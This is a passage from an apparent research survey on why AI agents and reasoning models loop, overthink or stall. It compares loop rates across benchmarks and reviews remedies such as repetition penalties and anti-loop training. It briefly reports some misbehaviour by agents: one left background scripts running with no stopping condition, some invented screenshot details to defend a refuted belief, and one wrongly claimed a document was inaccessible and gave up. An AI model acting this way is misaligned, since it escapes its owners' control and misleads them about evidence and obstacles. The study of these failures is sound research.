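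These measures can give conflicting results even in the small billing example. At the start, the agent is two steps from the goal because it has to delete one of the discounts and rerun the test. Suppose the subgoals are to find the cause, remove it and pass the test.

| What the agent does | Distance to the goal | Subgoal completed | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both files and finds the two discounts | stays at 2 | yes | yes |
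| Reinstalls the testing library | stays at 2 | no | yes, an installation log |
| Deletes one discount | falls to 1 | yes | almost none |

Measuring distance doesn't separate the useful reading from the useless reinstallation, because neither changes the files. Measuring new information counts both as progress. New information is also a weak sign of progress in real runs. In the CodeGym tests, repeated calls that returned something new were associated with more failures. Counting completed subgoals works best here, but only because the list fits this solution, and an agent working on one hard subgoal for a long time would look stuck.

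The obvious way to score a list is to count its different correct entries. After the two-neuron edit, E2B looped less often on new prompts with a fixed set of answers, but the share of correct entries it produced fell from about 80% to 70%. This decline was not visible in the loop count.

*DyCon* (2026) uses a language model to find the earliest step in written reasoning that contains the correct answer, then divides that step's position by the total number of steps. If the answer first appears at step 6 of 20, the ratio is 0.3 and the other 70% of the steps come later, though some of them may be sensible checking. The ratio is undefined for responses that never reach the answer, where a measure of being stuck would be most useful.

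*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) asks the model for an answer at various points in its reasoning and finds where accuracy is highest. Across six open models and four groups of benchmarks, 64.3% of the thinking tokens on average came after that point. This figure probably overstates the waste. If accuracy stayed flat and only the measurements varied, the highest one would fall about halfway through on average, so about half the tokens would come after it even though the answers never got worse.

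### Defending a refuted hypothesis

An agent can gather new evidence at every step and still make no progress if it keeps a wrong explanation. Luo and colleagues call this *failed backtracking*. In their example, a model proposes an ankle fracture, which an X-ray rules out. Instead of considering soft-tissue damage, the model then proposes a tiny fracture that X-rays can't show. In one of their test cases, an agent's working diagnosis was a spinal infection. When the MRI came back negative, the agent described the scan as showing swelling in the bone marrow and kept the diagnosis.

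In Graph of States, the method Luo and colleagues propose, software, rather than the model, decides when to backtrack. The method arranges hypotheses in levels, from general to specific, and the model gives each one a confidence score. If new evidence makes a general hypothesis less likely than one of its rivals, the software deletes everything below that level and continues from the strongest rival. In the ankle example, once soft-tissue damage scored higher than a fracture, the software would delete the tiny-fracture hypothesis and those for any other specific kind of fracture.

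Luo and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1 on 138 medical cases and 150 computer-system faults, with at most three rounds of investigation. They reported failed backtracking rates of 52.78% for the eight comparison methods combined and 30.90% for Graph of States. They describe these as shares of failed cases, but the percentages match whole numbers out of 288, the total number of cases. If they are shares of all cases, the most common error under Graph of States would affect 161 cases, which is more than the number the method failed, so it is unclear what the percentages are shares of.

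The effect on success is clearer. Graph of States found the exact cause of 70.67% of the system faults, compared with 34.00% for the best alternative. In medicine, the figures were 31.88% and 23.19%. Without the component that controls when to backtrack or go into more detail, the medical figure fell to 12.32% and the cost per case rose from $0.12 to $0.17. But the software backtracks only if the model detects that the evidence contradicts its hypothesis. About three quarters of the remaining backtracking failures were in medicine, and Luo and colleagues attribute them mainly to a lack of clinical knowledge.

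In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in newer models. They tested agents on CAPTCHAs, with at most 50 steps per attempt and each model's recommended or default sampling settings. They examined 293 failed attempts by three open models, including Kimi K3. In 68% of them, the decisive mistake appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned their mistaken belief at least once in 89.4% of the attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts, the model worked out the correct solution, and in 36 of those it went back to its original answer.

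In 74% of the attempts, the models defended a wrong belief by describing a detail that wasn't in the screenshot. This share rose from 58% in the quarter of attempts with the least thinking to 85% in the quarter with the most. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned these labels, and a researcher who checked 50 attempts agreed with 92% of them. The sample understates how often models correct themselves because it contains only failures, and a model that abandons its mistake in time will often solve the puzzle.

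Models can also give up ideas too easily. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites 2025 research on this failure, called underthinking, which found that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. A model that keeps switching may never finish an argument, even if it never repeats a sentence. But hard problems probably cause both more switching and more wrong answers, so these figures don't show that switching causes the wrong answers.

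### Thinking instead of acting

Unlike a model that reasons only in text, an agent can try something and see what happens. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents that relied on their own reasoning when they should have tested it. For *The Danger of Overthinking*, they ran 19 models in OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Some agents wrote ever more elaborate plans without carrying them out, which the researchers call *analysis paralysis*. Others issued several dependent actions at once without waiting for results, or quit because they predicted failure.

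Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature zero, scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10 without being told whether the agent had succeeded. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores solved fewer problems. Comparing runs on the same problems gives better evidence that the score is meaningful. OpenAI's o1 at low reasoning effort solved 21.0% of the problems. When the researchers ran it twice on each problem and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%.

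The score measures neglect of feedback, so it doesn't cover every way of being stuck. The judge's instructions include an example of a perfect 0 in which an agent keeps retrying similar configurations but waits for feedback each time. An agent in an action loop could therefore score very well.

A high score doesn't simply mean that the model thought for too long, since o1 averaged 2.77 at low effort and 2.43 at high effort. Cuadron and colleagues call the low-effort score 35% higher, but these averages differ by only 14%.

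Ding and colleagues found that models that used more thinking tokens on their puzzles tended to solve fewer of them. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% with an average of 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 solved 32.0% with 24,015. Yet raising a model's effort setting often helped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6% at its lowest setting and 74.4% at its highest, although Gemini 3.8 Flash's score hardly changed. The comparison between models therefore doesn't show that thinking is harmful. The stronger models used thinking more selectively. GPT-6 Astra, for example, used 2.3 times as many thinking tokens on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest quarter.

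Thinking can lead an agent to skip a necessary action. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that wrongly reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. In another case, the agent did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, but with thinking disabled, the same agent correctly used the code tool.

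### Stalls between agents

When several agents share a task, the system can stall even if each agent follows its instructions. Suppose the shop adds a second agent to review fixes to its billing program. If the reviewer always finds something to improve and the coding agent always revises its work, the fix never reaches the shop. Each message can be new and reasonable, so a detector that looks for repeats in either agent's output would find nothing.

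In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat server and their own virtual machines for two weeks. To produce an endless exchange, a researcher told two agents based on Kimi K2.5 to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for at least nine days and designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. They used about 60,000 tokens, no more than two long reasoning responses can use. They had no goal, so they were stuck only in the sense that they were spending the owner's money on something the owner hadn't requested.

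People can also see a loop where there isn't one. In an earlier incident, two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

Some loops continue after the agent has finished. In another test, a researcher asked an agent to keep a file's timestamp up to date and watch for changes. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. A limit on the agent's steps would not have stopped the scripts, because they ran independently of it.

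### Code with no limit on repetition

*When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for potential endless loops in the code around the model. It maps how model calls, tool calls, retries and handovers between agents lead to one another. It then searches for cycles that can keep making expensive calls or adding to the agent's history, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. For example, a limit of ten turns per revision doesn't stop a coding agent from revising forever if there is no limit on the number of revisions.

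The tool reported 74 faults in a scan of 6,549 open-source agent projects, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, or 0.7% of those scanned. The most common were unlimited retries (17), unlimited series of tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14). These faults allow endless repetition, but the figures don't show how often it happens in use. The scan also doesn't cover agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code.

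In one confirmed case, a program prompts the model for a plan until it gets one it can read and accept. If it can't read the plan, it ignores the error and prompts the model again. In another confirmed case, an example customer-service assistant from NVIDIA responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again. Both programs would keep calling the model even if it gave a different bad answer every time.

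### What a better model would fix

Unlimited retries have to be fixed in the harness. A better model would produce fewer unreadable plans and so trigger the fault less often, but only a limit in the code guarantees that the retries end. The harness also needs changing when it gives an agent no way to stop. In Shapira and colleagues' study, one agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next message anyway. The harness passed on every message and had no mute function, so the researchers conclude that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed.

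The harness can affect overthinking as much as the model does. When Cuadron and colleagues let o1 call tools through its built-in function-calling format instead of writing the calls as text, the share of problems it solved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. On a separate test of tool use, the same change raised o1's result only from 36% to 41%, so the researchers doubt that the format explains the whole improvement.

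The instructions can matter too. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) studied the opposite problem, agents that edit code when there is nothing to fix. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's effort from low to extra high increased the share of cases where it correctly left the code alone from 61.5% to only 65.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Changing the prompt helped more, and the researchers suggest telling agents explicitly that making no change is a valid outcome.

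An agent can recognise that it is stuck and still not find a way out. In *System Switch* (2026), a language model occasionally advised a faster model that was playing a video game. It often identified the problem correctly, such as a door that needed a key the player didn't have. Yet 22 of its 24 pieces of advice were to collect the nearest item, and it never suggested exploring. After the researchers added basic rules of the game, a ban on repeats and a minimum length for plans, 12 of 13 pieces of advice on one map were to look for the key. But over thirty games the advice was often wrong again, because knowledge that helped on one map misled the model on another.

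When the model lacks a fact, a better model or access to a reliable source could help. A search tool would let Gemma look up an episode title instead of guessing again. Perception errors are harder for a harness to fix. They caused 57.1% of the classified failures by the three strongest models in Ding and colleagues' study. Even in tasks where the agent received a new screenshot after every action, misreading the screen accounted for 85 of 129 failures.

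## Loop rates in agents on easy and hard tasks

In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), language models played WikiRace, and Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy games and 86% of hard ones. Few studies of agents separate easy tasks from hard ones, so this is some of the most direct evidence that agents loop more on harder tasks. However, the hard games also lasted much longer, and the rule for counting loops was loose.

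### Following links on Wikipedia

In WikiRace, the agent starts at one Wikipedia article and must reach another by following links in at most 30 steps. At each step it sees the titles of the current page, the target, every page visited so far and up to 50 links, but no article text. Difficulty depends on the length of the shortest route, which is 3 or 4 links in the 200 easy games, 5 or 6 in the 150 medium ones, and 7 or 8 in the 100 hard ones.

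A game counts as looping if the agent visits any page more than once. This includes sensible backtracking, such as returning from a dead end to the page on France to try a different link.

| Model | Difficulty | Games with a loop | Looping games solved | All games solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easy | 13% | 62% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | Medium | 73% | 29% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Medium | 73% | 17% | 39% |
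| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard | 86% | 10% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hard | 92% | 12% | 18% |

(For Claude Opus 4.5, the main text says that only 1% of looping hard games succeeded. The appendix gives 12%, which fits the overall success rate much better.)

Loops and failures nearly coincide in this game. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 26 of the 200 easy games and solved 16 of those; the other ten were its only failures on easy games. It solved all 14 hard games in which it didn't loop and about 9 of the 86 in which it did. Across models, Ziomek and colleagues found that the success rate fell by 1.02 percentage points for every additional percentage point in the loop rate. The slope would be close to −1 if models solved almost every game without a loop and failed almost every game with one.

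This doesn't show that loops cause the failures, because almost any failed game will contain a revisit, whatever went wrong. A game ends only when the agent reaches the target or runs out of steps, so an agent that fails without a loop has to visit about 30 different pages.

Length explains part of the gap between easy and hard games. Gemini 3 Pro took about 4 steps to solve an easy game and 12 to solve a hard one, and each failure took 30. Including failures, its games averaged about 6 steps on the easy level and 26 on the hard one. If every step carried the same risk of a revisit, the 13% loop rate in easy games would imply loops in about half of the hard games. The actual rate was 86%, which suggests that difficulty increases looping beyond its effect on length. This estimate is rough, because an agent that has seen more pages has more pages to return to, and because loops themselves make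 games longer.

Repeated visits to a single page are better evidence that agents get stuck. On hard games, GPT-5 Nano visited its most-visited page 7.1 times on average and Kimi K2 6.2 times, far more than sensible backtracking would require.

In one hard game, Gemini 3 had to get from the Megalocaria page to the page for Rojhuwas, a village in the Indian state of Haryana. By step 8 it had reached Rewari, the headquarters of the right district. It then spent most of the remaining steps moving between Rewari and Bawal, a smaller administrative area, because it expected each page to list the local villages. The prompt listed the pages it had visited but not its reasons for choosing them, which may have made the model more likely to repeat the same reasoning.

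A loop can also be temporary. On the way from Luminogram to Ionides, a family of art collectors, Gemini 3 twice moved from the Parthenon page to Athens for much the same reasons. When it reached the Parthenon page again at step 26, it wrote that it was in a loop, moved to Ephesus instead, and later solved the game.

Recognising a loop is usually not enough to escape it. Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games by Gemini 3 and 18 by Claude Opus 4.5, half of which were failures. In nearly all the looping games, the model wrote that it had already visited the page, but it often kept alternating between neighbouring pages until it reached the limit. The loop rate doesn't show how well a model recovers. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B looped equally often on medium games, but Kimi K2 solved nearly twice as many of the games in which it looped.

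### Loops as a share of actions

Xu and colleagues measured how much of an agent's activity goes into loops in two OdysseyArena environments, the one with linked lights and one in which the agent has to find compatible versions of software packages. An action counts towards the *loop ratio* if the agent immediately repeats it in the same state and neither attempt makes progress. The agents ran at temperature 0.6, with at most 200 steps for the lights and 120 for the software.

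Models with higher loop ratios solved fewer tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, solving 44% of the lights tasks and 66% of the software tasks, while people solved 82% and 78%. The lights tasks are hard mainly because the agent doesn't know the rules. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the rules, its success rate rose from 28% to 100%. Comparing loop ratios with and without the rules would help show how much looping comes from not knowing what to try.

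*TIDE* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports loop ratios for 17 models in five environments. Besides ALFWorld's household tasks, they are a block-stacking puzzle, Sudoku, a simulated online shop called WebShop, and FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent crosses ice without falling into a hole. A *cycle* is a sequence of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, and it counts as a loop if it repeats the cycle immediately before it. The ratio is

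loop ratio = number of actions in repeated cycles / total number of actions

If an agent in FrozenLake moves left, right, left, right and ends where it started, the first two moves are a cycle and the last two are a loop, so the loop ratio is 50%. The table shows each model's loop ratio, with its success rate in brackets.

| Model | Blocks | FrozenLake | Sudoku | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
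| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.0% (7%) | 63.3% (6%) | 15.7% (1%) | 10.4% (9%) | 17.5% (7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2% (32%) | 5.4% (12%) | 14.7% (4%) | 0.9% (16%) | 2.1% (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15.8% (40%) | 32.0% (59%) | 22.5% (29%) | 0.3% (52%) | 36.7% (15%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 28.5% (77%) | 9.8% (91%) | 34.3% (55%) | 4.4% (57%) | 4.5% (12%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 1.0% (64%) | 37.7% (61%) | 4.2% (77%) | 0.5% (62%) | 5.7% (21%) |
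| gpt-oss-120b | 1.0% (100%) | 0.7% (99%) | 0.0% (97%) | 9.5% (51%) | 9.2% (26%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% (98%) | 0.0% (97%) | 0.1% (93%) | 0.0% (81%) | 0.0% (41%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% (100%) | 0.2% (100%) | 0.1% (99%) | 0.0% (81%) | 0.0% (43%) |

A model doesn't always loop most in the environment where it succeeds least. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had its second-highest loop ratio in FrozenLake, where it succeeded most often. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 12% of the FrozenLake tasks but spent little of its time in loops, so it mostly failed in other ways. In Sudoku and the block puzzle, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B solved nearly twice as many tasks as the ordinary version but also had a higher loop ratio.

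*TIDE* concludes that larger models in a family consistently loop less, but its figures contain exceptions. In FrozenLake, the loop ratio rises from 32.0% to 37.7% between the smaller and larger Qwen3 instruct models, and from 5.4% to 9.5% between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. In most of the other comparisons, the larger model loops less.

The strongest models in the table hardly looped, even on tasks they often failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed more than half of the WebShop tasks but had a loop ratio of 0.0% there. One likely reason is that an agent in WebShop can fail by buying the wrong product, which ends the run. In WikiRace, a wrong choice only leads to another page and another choice, so a failing agent has many more chances to loop.

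### A decision model that doesn't write reasoning

Jev, the decision model that picks from a list of permitted actions, often looped when it worked alone. The counts below use the state–action rule of Yu and colleagues, which starts counting at the third attempt. Each task had a limit of 100 actions.

| | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a repeat | 44 of 134 | 64 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
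| Solved, with a repeat | 14 of 44 | 3 of 64 | 7 of 51 |
| Solved, without a repeat | 90 of 90 | 36 of 36 | 47 of 49 |
| Repeated steps in failed runs | 48% | 88% | 77% |

Every failed run in ALFWorld and MapReader contained a repeat. All of Jev's failures in these two environments lasted the full 100 actions, which gave it far more chances to repeat than its successes did. But Jev was usually still looping when it reached the limit. In every MapReader and cooking run that reached it, repeats made up at least half of the last 20 actions.

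In the cooking game, which involves preparing ingredients for a meal, an agent can also lose immediately by ruining an ingredient it needs. Jev lost this way in three games, two of them without any repeats. The published counts combine the games' five difficulty levels, so they don't show whether Jev looped more on the harder recipes.

### Web and data tasks

In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) ran two agents on the 812 tasks of WebArena, which uses working copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. One agent chose each action as it went, and the other wrote a full plan first. Both used GPT-4o mini at temperature 1.0 with at most 30 steps. Averaged over tasks, 21% of the first agent's actions repeated the previous action, compared with 19% of the planner's.

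These percentages may be too high. Shahnovsky and Dror define a repetitive action as one identical to the action before it, so clicking the same filter twice should count as one repeat. But in their worked example they count both clicks, giving two repetitive actions out of six. If the reported figures follow the example and most repeats come in pairs, the share under the written definition would be about half as high.

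The planner also took more steps, averaging 20.2 per task compared with the other agent's 15.0. Multiplying each agent's average steps by its average percentage of repetitive actions suggests that the planner made more repetitive actions per task, about 3.8 compared with 3.2, despite its smaller percentage.

The harness probably lowered the repeated-step share for both agents, because it stopped a run when the agent kept repeating an action on an unchanged page. Suppose an agent takes ten different actions and then repeats the last one indefinitely. With a limit of 30 steps, 20 of its 30 actions are repeats, or 67%. If the harness stops it after three repeats, the share is 3 of 13, or 23%. The run contains a loop either way, so stopping early affects the repeated-step share much more than the loop rate.

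In the study of data agents by Sourati and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash repeated an identical action in 28% to 29% of their runs. The agents kept their full history, had up to 300 steps, and ran at each provider's default settings. Both models often gave up on tasks that other models could solve, usually after looking at every kind of source the task required.

A model can also avoid loops by taking few or no actions. GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the tasks without using a tool, and GPT-5.4 answered 24% that way. A run with no actions can't contain a repeated action, so a low loop rate in these models would not necessarily mean they were good at avoiding repeats.

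Chen and colleagues express this trade-off as an upper limit on activity. Suppose an agent can't tell new actions from repeats after the harness has compressed its history, so each later action has at least a probability δ of being a repeat. If the agent makes at most ε repeats per task on average, and W is the number of actions it takes after compression, then

E[W] ≤ ε / δ

where E[W] is the average of W over tasks. If δ is 0.2, an agent that averages at most one repeat can take at most five actions per task after compression. To loop less without becoming less active, it has to get better at recognising repeats. Chen and colleagues therefore report the number of steps alongside their loop rates.

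### The rates side by side

The table lists loop rates for written reasoning and for agents. Some rows give the share of runs that contain a loop, and others give the share of actions that are repeats. A blank cell means the value isn't known.

| Task and study | Model | What the rate counts | Temperature | Limit | Easy | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, written reasoning (Pipis and colleagues) | OpenThinker3-1.5B | Responses with 20 copies of a 30-token sequence | 0 | 30,000 tokens | 13% | 51% | 30% |
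| WikiRace (Ziomek and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro | Games in which the agent revisits a page | | 30 steps | 13% | 86% | |
| CodeGym, full history (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Runs that repeat a call and get the same output | 0 | 30 rounds | | | 29% |
| CodeGym, history summarised beyond 4,096 tokens (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Runs that repeat a call and get the same output | 0 | 30 rounds | | | 57% |
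| Data questions (Sourati and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash | Runs that repeat an identical action | Provider's default | 300 steps | | | 28–29% |
| ALFWorld (Yu and colleagues) | Jev | Runs with an action taken at least three times in one state | None, picks from scores | 100 actions | | | 33% |
| MapReader (Yu and colleagues) | Jev | Runs with an action taken at least three times in one state | None, picks from scores | 100 actions | | | 64% |
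| Cooking game (Yu and colleagues) | Jev | Runs with an action taken at least three times in one state | None, picks from scores | 100 actions | | | 51% |
| FrozenLake (*TIDE*) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Actions in a cycle that repeats the previous one | | | | | 32% |
| WebArena (Shahnovsky and Dror) | GPT-4o mini, step by step | Actions that repeat the previous one | 1.0 | 30 steps, stops on repeats | | | 21% |

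The safest comparisons are between easy and hard tasks in the same row, and between the two CodeGym rows, which differ only in how the harness handled the history. The three Jev rows use the same model and limit, but in ALFWorld the repeat counter can reset during a run, which tends to lower the loop rate. MapReader and the cooking game are therefore easier to compare with each other than with ALFWorld.

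The overall rates of 30% for AIME, 29% for CodeGym and 28–29% for data questions measure different things under different limits, so their similarity doesn't support the claim that agents loop "up to 30%" of the time. The 13% rates for easy tasks in the first two rows match only by coincidence, since one counts long runs of copied text and the other counts a single return to a page.

Even studies that share an environment can be hard to compare. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) also tests agents in WebShop, but its loop rate is the share of runs in which the agent alternates between two actions (A, B, A, B) at least once. A 50-step run with one such pattern counts as a looping run by that measure, while *TIDE* would count at most two of the 50 actions as looping.

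The effect of temperature is also uncertain. Qwen3-8B looped slightly more often on CodeGym at temperature 0.7 than at zero. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) found the opposite in agents built on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them strictly in order. These agents retried actions more at the lower temperature in 21 of 24 comparisons. The retry score is the number of retries divided by the number of steps allowed, so an agent that solves a task early tends to score low. Higher temperatures might have lowered the score partly by helping agents finish sooner.

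### What makes a task hard

The studies also define difficulty differently. Pipis and colleagues ranked AIME problems by each model's accuracy, so the same problem could be hard for one model and easy for another. Ziomek and colleagues used the length of the shortest route between two pages, which is the same for every model. But this makes hard games longer by design, which confounds difficulty with the number of chances to loop.

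The harness also affects the difficulty of WikiRace. If a page has more than 50 links, the agent normally sees the 50 closest to the target. When Ziomek and colleagues kept only the best link and filled the rest of the list at random, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on medium games fell from 53% to 33%, while GPT-5 Mini's hardly changed. So a route of the same length can be much harder for some models, depending on which other links the harness shows.

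The link Sourati and colleagues found between longer tasks and looping comes only from agents that worked from a rewritten memory instead of their full history. On one benchmark, a set of business questions called DataClaw, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 model calls with the rewritten memory, while none did with the full history. The effect of task length on looping may therefore depend on how the harness manages the history.

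Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers and found that failures compound nonlinearly with task length, though a constant risk of error per step could also produce that pattern. As with written reasoning, a fairer test of difficulty would compare easy and hard runs at the same step and account for easy runs that have already ended.

### Stronger and newer models

The published rates probably exaggerate how much the best agents loop, because researchers who study loops need models that produce them. Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen3-8B, and Yu and colleagues used Jev to test whether a language model could help a faster model that gets stuck. Across all 17 models in *TIDE*, the median loop ratio was 5.3% in FrozenLake, where the highest was 63.3%, and 0.5% in ALFWorld.

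None of these studies reports a loop rate for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The best evidence for slightly older models comes from Yu and colleagues, who also had seven language models attempt Jev's tasks on their own at temperature zero. GPT-6 Astra solved all 334 tasks, averaging 9.5 actions in ALFWorld, 12.7 in MapReader and 15.0 in the cooking game. GLM-5.3 solved almost as many, with similar averages. Runs this short leave little room for long loops, even under greedy decoding.

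It is less clear whether Qwen3.8-Flash looped in the cooking game, where it failed 18 of 100 games and averaged 23.4 actions. If its successful games took about 15 actions, as GPT-6 Astra's did, the failed ones would have averaged about 60. Some of them may well contain loops, but the averages can't show whether the model was repeating itself or trying new things. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed eight cooking games without reaching the limit, and six of those failures came from an irreversible mistake. Jev, by contrast, reached the limit in 43 of its 46 failures.

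Sourati and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on data questions. When given their full history, these models spent almost all their runs on productive work, such as quick lookups or exploring the data before a calculation. GLM-4.7-Flash spent 14% of its runs in long stretches of repetition. The three newer models still failed on 28% to 38% of the tasks, most often because they computed a wrong value after looking at the data.

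On the longest third of the tasks, however, replacing their history with a rewritten memory made them repeat actions, loop and run out of budget more often.

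## What reduces looping and drift, and by how much

A remedy can stop an agent from repeating itself without helping it finish the task, and the reverse can also happen. Chen and colleagues found both when they tested a wide range of remedies on the same 300 CodeGym tasks. A repetition penalty increased Qwen3-8B's looping from 57.3% to 65.7% of runs, but also raised the share of tasks it solved from 25.1% to 29.0%. Their own training method, *DeLoop*, cut looping to 6.1% of runs but raised the share of tasks solved only to 25.9%.

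The harness summarised the history beyond 4,096 tokens in every row but the second. All runs had at most 30 rounds, and all except those in the temperature row used greedy decoding.

| Remedy | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Keep the full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 |
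| Refuse repeated calls (refused calls count as repeats) | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Make a stuck agent criticise its own work | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Send a stuck agent a reminder | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| End the run when the agent is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Train on solved runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each repeat | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
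| DeLoop with extra pairs from other environments | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |
| Only the pairs from other environments | 55.3% | 31.3% | 15.1 |

A success rate of 25% on 300 tasks has a margin of error of about ±5 points, and most rows come from a single run of the tasks. Many of the differences in success rate could therefore be due to chance, but the large differences in loop rate could not.

### Changing how the model picks tokens

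Raising the temperature is only a partial fix for text loops, because the model's mistaken probabilities stay the same. A repetition penalty acts on the repeated tokens directly, but a fixed penalty can be too small. If q is the probability of the next token in a loop, d the amount subtracted from its score and π the top-p threshold, Chen and Wang show that the token remains the only candidate as long as

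logit(q) − d ≥ logit(π), where logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q))

The penalty has to exceed 2.4 to lower the loop token's probability from 0.99 to below the threshold of 0.9, and 4.7 to lower it from 0.999. Since each repetition tends to make the next one more likely, a penalty that would break a loop early on may be too small later. A larger penalty also discourages necessary repetition, such as reusing a variable name in a program.

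A method called DRY gets around this by raising the penalty exponentially with the length of the repeated passage. However, certain tokens, called breakers, reset the length count. These are typically line breaks and punctuation marks, which are common in structured output such as tables and data files. If the longest stretch of the loop without a breaker has g tokens, the penalty can't exceed

λ × b^(g − 1 − a)

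where λ, b and a are settings for the strength, the growth rate and the length of repetition allowed without a penalty. With λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2, a five-token stretch gets a penalty of at most 2.45. That is just enough at a probability of 0.99 and far too little at 0.999.

Chen and Wang found the most loops in structured output. Under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its responses to prose prompts and 21% of its responses to structured prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. Their extension of DRY, called DRY-C, eliminated loops that ran to the token limit in five models. Reasoning accuracy was no lower than with DRY, and coverage of the requested items stayed within 2.3 points.

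Penalizing repeated tokens doesn't necessarily reduce repeated actions. In the CodeGym runs, both the repetition penalty and the higher temperature made the agent run about two steps longer, which gave it more chances to repeat a call. The extra steps may also have helped it solve more tasks, although the gains of about four points are within the margin of error.

### Training against text loops

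*Final-token preference optimisation* changes the model's probabilities at the point where a loop begins. It started as a way to suppress overused phrases, and Liquid AI adapted it to loops under the name Antidoom. *Jais 3* describes the procedure in detail.

First, the model answers many prompts at temperatures of 0.1 to 0.4, where loops are common. When a detector finds a loop, the software goes back to the first token of the first repetition. Suppose the billing agent writes "The total should be 27. Let me check the discount." and then starts the same passage again. The second "The" is the *rejected* token. The *chosen* tokens are alternatives, such as "Since" or "Now", that are among the model's 20 most likely tokens at that position and have at least 1% of the probability of the best alternative. The method therefore needs neither correct answers nor a stronger model to write better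 text.

Training then raises the scores of the chosen tokens relative to the rejected one. If z_c is the score of chosen token c and z_r that of the rejected token, the margin is Δ_c = z_c − z_r, and each chosen token adds

w_c × ln(1 + exp(ε − Δ_c)), with w_c = (ε − Δ_c) / ε, limited to between 0 and 1

to the loss, which the software averages over the chosen tokens. The team used ε = 2. If "Now" starts one point below "The", its contribution is 3.05. It falls to 0.66 when "Now" is one point ahead and to zero when it is two points ahead. A second part of the loss penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens, so that the model's behaviour elsewhere stays much the same.

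The team stopped training once, on average, 35% of the chosen tokens were more likely than the rejected one. This can be enough because, under greedy decoding, only one alternative has to be more likely than the rejected token to keep the loop from starting there.

Averaged over the six Jais models and three temperatures, the loop rate fell from 13.8% to 1.2%. The drop was largest at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.1, loop rates across the models fell from between 7.0% and 37.5% to between 0.1% and 1.6%. Reinforcement learning then lowered the average to 0.6%. The reward for following instructions included a penalty for repetition, which may have contributed.

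The effect on accuracy was smaller. The anti-loop training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on Arabic benchmarks by about two points. Large gains weren't possible at ordinary temperatures, because this model had looped in only 7.7% of responses at a temperature of 0.6 before the training. Liquid AI reports that every evaluation score improved for its early LFM2.5-2.6B model.

These loop rates may overstate how many responses the training fixed. *Jais 3* selects training examples and measures the result with the same detector, which misses loops in which the wording changes. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* found that a model that no longer loops by this measure can still fail to finish, both after this kind of training and after edits to neurons.

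### Training an agent on its own loops

DeLoop applies a similar idea to actions. Chen and colleagues ran the agent on training tasks and looked for calls that repeated an earlier call and got the same output. For each repeat, they searched the rest of the run for the first action that was neither a repeat nor the same call. They labeled the repeat as the rejected action and this later action as the chosen one, and discarded the example if the run had no such action.

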